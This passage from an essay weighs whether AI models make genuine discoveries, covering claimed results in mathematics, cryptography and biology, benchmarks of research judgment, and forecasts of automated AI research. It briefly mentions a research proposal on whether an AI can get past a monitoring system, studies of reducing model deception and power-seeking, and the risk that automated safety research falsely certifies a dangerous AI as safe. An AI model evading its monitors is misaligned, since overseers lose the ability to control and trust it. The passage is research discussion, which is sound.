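The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ switches, a number with 78 digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the actual settings that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

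The evidence for the speed-up is mathematical proof, because no computer can hold an input large enough to confirm it by running the program. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step against the rules of logic. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, and Szeider found that OpenAI's does, for a slightly weaker bound.

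Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The question itself came from Impagliazzo and Paturi, who posed it 27 years earlier.

The answer was new, and the method was probably a new combination of existing ideas. Anthropic's 92 references include papers on satisfiability, networks of tensors (multidimensional tables of numbers) and the octonions, a number system with eight dimensions. Two companies' models reached the result at about the same time, which also suggests that the necessary tools were already in the literature. Human researchers often make simultaneous discoveries too, so this doesn't make the result a lesser achievement.

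Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the proof completely unreadable, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in China Science Daily. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. Part of the difficulty may have been suspecting that the hypothesis was false. Similarly, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress on the 1946 conjecture because they believed it was true. The number of years a problem has been open is therefore a poor measure of the reasoning needed to solve it.

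### Navier–Stokes and an unpublished method

Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid. Smithsonian Magazine describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean.

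According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and began work on 1 September. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent.

The answer was new, but people disagree about where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his colleague Levent Alpöge had been using a particular method on a related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning of their work, and OpenAI denies this. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) adds that Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool, and that OpenAI says his prompts from the previous two months could not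 have influenced its model.

An idea can also reach a model through the people who direct it. If someone at OpenAI had heard that a certain method was working and mentioned it in a prompt, the agents could have skipped most of the unpromising approaches. No public evidence shows that this happened. If it did, the agents still had to turn a method for one problem into a complete proof for another, which requires far more than recall. But a person would have chosen the method, which may have been the hardest step.

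OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the prompts and dated records of the agents' work. It could also run the model again with instructions written by outsiders and see which method it chose. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up without any outside force, for which they relied heavily on AI.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A digital signature proves who sent a message. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker tries to work out the private key from the public one. The weakness in HAWK was in the algorithm itself, unlike earlier flaws Claude had found in cryptographic software, which were programming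 mistakes.

The method of attack was new. TweakTown reports that it exploits a hidden symmetry in the scheme. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that the attack cuts the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. TweakTown puts one full recovery at 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At that speed, 2⁶⁴ steps would have taken about 28,000 years.

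Anyone can check this attack on HAWK by testing whether a recovered private key produces valid signatures. Anthropic released its code and two public keys that it had successfully attacked. The improvement is an estimate for the two larger versions of HAWK, which remain impractical to attack. Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that HAWK was never deployed and that the attack doesn't transfer to the related Falcon scheme.

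Claude worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Anthropic's figures don't show how much the researcher steered the work. The first premise of the argument from novelty is better supported here than it was for the Erdős problems. Experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses in HAWK, and anyone who had found this one would have had good reason to publish it.

### A CRISPR-like system

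CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Its DNA contains a distinctive series of repeats. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found something similar, an enzyme with a pattern of repeats around it. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* explains that the enzyme was already known, and that the claimed discovery was the pattern of repeats, which nobody had described.

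Software can confirm that the repeats are in the database, but only laboratory experiments can show what they do. Their function was still unknown in early October. One biologist objected in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

It is also unclear whether the agents were first. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

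Coincidence is another possible explanation, since two groups that look for CRISPR-like repeats in the same public databases may well find the same ones. In that case the agents did make the discovery independently, but a discovery that two groups can make by searching is weak evidence of reasoning.

### Why proofs and programs reward search

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

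1 − 0.999^N

For 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is more than 99.99 percent. About ten will be right, and an exact checker such as Lean will identify them.

Laboratory experiments sometimes confirm false ideas. If p is the share of ideas that are true, f is the share of false ideas that pass the test, and every true idea passes, the share of passing ideas that are true is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

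If p is 1 in 1,000 and f is 5 percent, this comes to 2 percent. The 10,000 attempts now produce about ten true results and 500 false ones, and more attempts don't improve the proportion. Scientists can repeat the experiments to remove the false results, but each repetition takes time and materials. An experiment can also measure the wrong thing, as when Claude Opus 4.7 tracked particles too briefly to see a force reverse. Success with proofs and code may therefore not carry over to experimental science, even if the model's ideas are equally good in both.

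Search also makes a success harder to interpret. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can produce the same published proof as a model that solves it every time, so evaluators also need the number of failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives some figures for OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems given to a model. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 percent of all the problems.

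Most of these results didn't need a huge search, though. Leech and colleagues estimate that they took an average of very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens each, which rules out teams of 10,000 agents. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had on the rest.

Blind search can't explain such results. A proof with 60 choices between two options has about 10¹⁸ possible routes, and the Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis produced only 14 million tokens, so it must have picked promising steps far more often than it would have by chance. It may have judged them by their resemblance to steps in older proofs, so the result is strong evidence against random trial and error but weaker evidence against pattern retrieval.

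Models combine judgment with trial and error. Anthropic describes how a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Its first 650 ideas all failed. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, and they ran thousands of numerical checks. Claude found a new lower bound on a related quantity but didn't prove the hypothesis.

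### Collins on closed problems and shared language

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. In the 1980s, people said that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws. Collins replies that BACON received data that already fitted those laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what would count as a result.

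In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) give the example of gravitational-wave physicists who explained in a 2014 study why they ignored a fringe paper. Collins and Thorne argue that this kind of judgment depends on unwritten knowledge that scientists build up in conversation. Collins holds that scientists learn to make such judgments by belonging to a group. On this view, intelligence is found in groups rather than in single brains, just as English belongs to its speakers as a whole. When scientists meet something unforeseen, they develop new language for it together, and a model that learns only from their texts takes no part in this.

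The 2026 cases don't refute Collins. Proofs and cryptographic attacks have fixed rules, and he considers molecular biology "hypernormal" science, in which researchers explore a domain whose basic elements they no longer dispute. But his position is hard to test if a field can be classed as closed after AI succeeds in it. To make it testable, he would have to name open problems in advance. Collins's answer to whether machines can reproduce human intelligence is "Not yet," but the article's introduction makes the stronger claim that AI can never make a genuine discovery without being involved with practising scientists.

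One reply to Collins is that a checked result holds however someone found it. A Lean proof is just as valid if its author belongs to no community, and a recovered HAWK key works whether or not anyone has discussed it. This is a good answer for mathematics and code, but it is less convincing for experimental science, where researchers first have to agree on what counts as a check.

Even in mathematics, people want more than a checked proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending hours as a student verifying every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's own manuscripts a form of "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Collins is right that this work is social,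 but a model can reason correctly before anyone has done it.

### Recombining known methods

Some researchers give AI less credit because it combines methods that people invented. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "adjacent possible" for ideas that existing knowledge makes available. They believe AI is superb at exploring these ideas, while the best human scientists also create new ways of framing a problem. Zahavy goes further and argues that language models are structurally unable to leap to new starting assumptions.

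Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers extend or recombine existing ideas. In Kuhn's account, physicists did this when they applied Galileo's analysis of a rolling ball to the pendulum and then to water flowing from a tank. A rule that disqualified AI discoveries for recombining existing ideas would also disqualify most human discoveries.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) found no discovery by a language model comparable to August Kekulé's realisation that benzene is a ring, but that realisation may itself have been a recombination. Kekulé took a familiar shape, from a daydream of a snake eating its own tail, and applied it to a molecule. He then needed reasoning to see that it fitted what chemists knew about benzene.

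The same distinction applies to models. A model may choose two known methods by retrieval, but showing that they work together on a new problem requires steps that depend on the problem's details. One of the strongest results in OpenAI's October release concerns the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the paper's stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. The model could not have retrieved that whole argument from earlier text, although it may have recalled how mathematicians reconciled other pairs of methods.

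A problem that known methods can't solve would be a better test of whether models can go beyond recombination. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow proposes P versus NP as a candidate. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and he believes answering it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. None of the October results brought a solution any closer, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). But Fortnow has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and in less than five years models were finding the proofs themselves.

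## What the distinction means for forecasts of automated research

Some forecasters expect AI to do most research within a few years, including research on AI itself. Many of them start from benchmark scores and project the trend forward. Sceptics argue that this makes their forecasts too early:

1. Most benchmark questions resemble cases in the models' training data.
2. Research more often involves cases that don't.
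3. Models succeed less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.
4. A benchmark score therefore overstates how well a model would do at research, and forecasts that extend its trend predict automated research too soon.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of familiar tasks and 40 percent of unfamiliar ones. On a benchmark in which 80 percent of the tasks are familiar, it scores

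0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

If only 40 percent of research tasks are familiar, its success rate at research is

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

To succeed at 80 percent of research tasks without improving on familiar ones, the model would have to succeed at 73 percent of the unfamiliar ones. If its success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose by ten percentage points a year, reaching 73 percent would take more than three years. A forecaster who mistook the benchmark score for the success rate at research would be more than three years too early.

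### Objections to the premises

Many benchmarks favour familiar cases, as sorting protein structures by similarity showed. But evaluators have begun to build tests from new problems, and forecasters can use those instead.

It is less clear that research depends on unfamiliar cases, because much of it is routine. Scientists clean data, adapt a known method to a new sample, or repeat an experiment with different settings. If 80 percent of research tasks are familiar, the model in the example succeeds at 80 percent of them, and its benchmark score is an accurate forecast.

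A model may also not need to solve an unfamiliar problem on its first attempt. If an exact check is available, such as a proof checker, a 40 percent chance of success per attempt becomes 92 percent over five independent attempts (1 − 0.6⁵). Search can then replace some of the insight, as it may have done in some AI solutions to open problems. But extra attempts don't help if the model always solves the same 40 percent of problems and never the rest, or if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

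Developers also keep retraining their models, so a case that is unfamiliar this year may be in next year's training data. If retraining raised the familiar share of research tasks from 40 to 70 percent, the model's success rate would rise from 60 to 75 percent. However, scientists move on to new questions once they answer the old ones. *Research is exploration* raises the question of how far research judgment carries over within a field, and how quickly it loses value as the frontier moves. If judgment loses value quickly, retraining may never catch up. The protein model Boltz-2 is a discouraging example, because its extra training data made more cases familiar but didn't improve its results on the rest.

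### When only part of the work speeds up

Automating the familiar part of research would still make the whole faster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of the time in a project goes to work that AI speeds up twentyfold, and that the other 20 percent doesn't speed up at all. A project of 100 days then takes 80/20 + 20 = 24 days. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

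1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.8 and s at 20, this gives a factor of about 4.2. Even if AI did its share instantly, the factor would be only 5, because the other 20 days would remain.

A fourfold gain would be enormous by historical standards, since it would fit ten years of research into less than two and a half. But a forecaster who noticed only the twentyfold gain would expect far more. The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that scientists keep doing the same mix of work. They could gain more if they chose projects with less slow work.

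### Models that choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can decide what experiment to run next, one of the less routine parts of research. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems in AI research and keep them secret. In a sample problem that they left out of the test, the task is to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

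The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, so the test doesn't depend on the first model's programming skill. The first model receives its solution's score on one set of data and plans the next experiment. The solution's final score comes from another set that the first model never has access to. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI.

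Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. The best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. OpenAI's o1, a much older model, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts could match its final result in about three of the 40 hours. Among the leading models of their time, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

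This is good evidence against a strong form of the sceptical argument, because the problems were new and had no solutions online. The methods were mostly familiar, though. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 compare 540 of the models' final solutions with the published literature. Some solutions tuned a known recipe, some combined known parts, and a few changed the structure of a part, but none contained a structural part that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the human experts' solutions, 72 percent of which combined known parts. On problems of this size, then, a lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from the experts.

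The study also shows a slower trend in the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts', which has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends probably differ because a run tends to improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a slightly better final result can take many more hours of experiments. The compute multiplier is more useful for forecasting how soon laboratories will reach a given result, while the slower trend is more relevant to how good the results will become.

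The models got a reliable score after every experiment, an advantage scientists often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four problems in which they didn't tell the model how they would score its work. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt these versions and might also have done worse on them.

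The transcripts also showed a weakness in how models weigh evidence. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

### Agents that search for fixes

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study of agents that run a whole cycle of research. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and shared the score, then tried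 again.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

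Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the people. Each person submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. A method that damaged the model's general abilities scored zero, and only the agents could then try something else. The study is strong evidence that agents can improve a score through repeated trials, but it is only weak evidence that their first ideas are better than a researcher's.

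The agents also relied heavily on published methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals followed one existing approach, and for power-seeking behaviour, 95 percent used one family of training methods. This looks like retrieval followed by search, and it worked. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to their results. In two further runs, the researchers accepted only proposals that a language model judged novel. The two resulting methods matched or beat the others on the target score, but in a separate audit one did much better and the other did worse.

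This approach worked well in an earlier experiment that had a clear score. Anthropic had nine agents look for ways to train a model without correct labels. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, they had closed 97 percent of the performance gap to a model trained with the correct labels.

### Models that judge research proposals

Scientists also have to decide which projects are worth starting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on this by showing them two proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. One such proposal would measure whether an AI trying to get past a monitoring system benefits from noticing side effects such as delays.

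Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and every other model did about as well as guessing.

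Claude Opus 5 was among the models that scored near chance, even though it came out after Fable 5. The lowest score was about 41 percent. On a test of this size, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so a score below 50 percent can be bad luck. It can also mean that the model consistently favors something the researchers don't.

Baig and colleagues found one such bias. The models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even when they saw the instructions that told the researchers not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Part of the failure therefore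 comes from a specific bias that developers may be able to correct.

### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI's ideas

Safety research is a small field, but a much larger survey covers ideas in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, took the central question and background from recent papers but left out the authors' hypotheses. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses, then sent each author five of them. The 6,749 scientists who responded returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea.

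On average, the ratings were in the middle of the scale. Models that answer without reasoning at length proposed ideas similar to one another's, while reasoning models proposed more varied ones. All the models proposed fewer null hypotheses than people did. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect, for example that a drug doesn't change how long people sleep. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose such ideas because journals rarely publish them. If so, models lack much of what scientists learn from failed experiments, which supports the sceptics. But the survey measured only what models proposed unprompted, and they might do better if asked for null hypotheses.

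The ratings don't show whether AI's ideas are worse than people's, because the authors didn't rate other scientists' ideas for comparison. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and nobody ran the experiments to see which hypotheses were true. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, date from 2024 and 2025, so the survey is weak evidence about the models that did best on TasteVal.

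Bao and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the scientists' ratings. The correlation between the models' scores and the scientists' was never above 0.35. Three models that were asked directly which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher were right 53 to 61 percent of the time. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it was right 69 percent of the time about which idea scientists considered more novel.

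For comparison, conference reviewers agree 61 percent of the time about which of two papers is better, though they judge whole papers rather than single ideas. The result supports the objection about retraining, because it shows that a model can learn to predict scientists' preferences from enough examples. It doesn't show that the model can tell which ideas will turn out to be true.

### Why choosing experiments went better than judging proposals

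Claude Opus 5 slightly outperformed the experts on the four TasteVal problems that also had harder versions, but did no better than chance on TASTE, so differences between models can't explain the contrast.

Feedback is a more likely explanation. A model that chooses a bad experiment in TasteVal sees a low score and can try something else, whereas a model that judges a proposal gets one attempt and no result to learn from. The agents that fixed faults in language models also had feedback, and the human researchers they beat did not. But the harder versions of TasteVal suggest that feedback is only part of the explanation. Even without knowing the scoring method, Opus 5 built its own tests and worked about half as efficiently as experts who knew it.

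Interpolation may also help. In another part of the TasteVal study, models had to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The trend across models has already closed half the gap between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. Each new experiment in such a run closely resembles others with known results, whereas a model judging a research proposal has no such results to draw on and has to work out from more general knowledge whether the idea is likely to succeed.

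The two tests also define success differently. TasteVal measures a result, whereas TASTE measures agreement with people. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in TASTE agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. About a fifth of their disagreements came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 57 researchers rated the same idea repeatedly, and each researcher's ratings were only moderately stable.

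A model could therefore have better judgment than the researchers and still score badly on TASTE. Carrying out a random sample of the proposals would show whose judgment was better, because evaluators could compare the models' and the researchers' choices with what worked.

So far, the evidence supports a narrower version of the sceptical argument. AI research is likely to speed up first where a trustworthy score exists, even on new problems, and later where people have to judge what is worth doing. The second kind of work also carries a danger that success rates don't measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. A count of finished studies would then show rapid progress that hadn't happened.

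### The forecasts of Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

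Patel argues that AI has advanced very quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer, above all mathematics. Much AI research also produces results that are easy to check, so he expects AI to advance quickly there too. Once AI automates that research, he thinks it will compress so much progress into a single year that the other fields will soon follow. He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up work at the leading companies, including an assessment by METR, an organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic.

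TasteVal and the automated alignment researchers support the step from mathematics to AI research, at least for problems with a clear score. TASTE is a reason to doubt that step, because a laboratory also has to choose its problems. The step from AI research to every other field has the least direct support. Experiments in biology or medicine can take months however good the researcher is, so they are like the 20 percent of work that doesn't speed up. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says he has long argued that current models are held back by their limited ability to learn on the job, and he does not claim that they could simply take over office work.

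In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague explained their longer timelines by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. That change needed new forms of agriculture, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. In the same way, very capable AI would be one of many things that have to change before the economy does. This resembles the calculation with 80 and 20 percent, in which the slowest parts limit the overall speed. The argument is stronger for the whole economy than for AI research, which a company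 can do largely inside its own data centres.

Erdil isn't sceptical about progress in general. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Some Steam games are new or obscure, so beating them all would be a fairly demanding test of performance on unfamiliar cases.

His dates and Patel's are also not directly comparable, because full automation includes physical work that an AI with expert knowledge might still be unable to do. Forecasts about AI research alone tend to give earlier dates. Lermen (2026) cites the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May gave a 60 percent probability of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

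### Trend lines are extrapolations too

Like any extrapolation, an extended trend line rests on an assumption, in this case that whatever produced the trend will go on working.

TasteVal shows how much depends on that assumption. If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 256-fold in two years. The study's margin of error for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the increase could be anywhere from 28-fold to 18,000-fold. At the rate before December 2025, it would be only about threefold. A forecaster who had extended that earlier trend would have underestimated progress, whereas the sceptical argument explains only why extending a trend can predict progress too early.

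Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into two existing forecasting models and call the results naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Model, the trend moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the other, an economic model, AI research could sustain its own acceleration for most plausible values of the main uncertain quantity, the return on better researchers, if AI runs the laboratory by itself. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it could do so only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. As in the 100-day project, the part of the work that AI doesn't do has a large effect on the result.

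Evaluators could make such forecasts more reliable by reporting scores separately for cases at different distances from the training data. This invented example shows what an overall score can hide:

| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Benchmark (80% familiar) | Research (40% familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 75% | 40% | 68% | 54% |
| New model A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
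| New model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Both new models raise the benchmark score from 68 to 80 percent, so they continue the same trend line. But Model A, which improved only on familiar tasks, gains six points at research, while Model B, which improved mainly on unfamiliar tasks, gains 26. With such results for several generations, a forecaster could extend a separate trend line for each level of task familiarity, then weight the lines by how much of each kind of work a particular field requires.

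Outside evaluators would have trouble measuring the distances, since developers rarely publish their training data. Developers could measure them and release only the scores for each group. Where nobody can search the training data, evaluators could classify solutions instead, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, and track how often models have to change a known method to succeed. Forecasters would also need to know how much of real research is familiar work and how much is unfamiliar. They could estimate this by sampling tasks from laboratories' records and measuring how closely each one resembles earlier work.

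Evaluators could also measure how quickly a model's knowledge goes out of date by testing the same unchanged model each month on problems that researchers had just begun to work on. Human experts would attempt the same problems as a check on difficulty. If the model's results fell quickly relative to the experts', its success would depend on frequent retraining, and a forecast would have to allow for the time and data that retraining takes.
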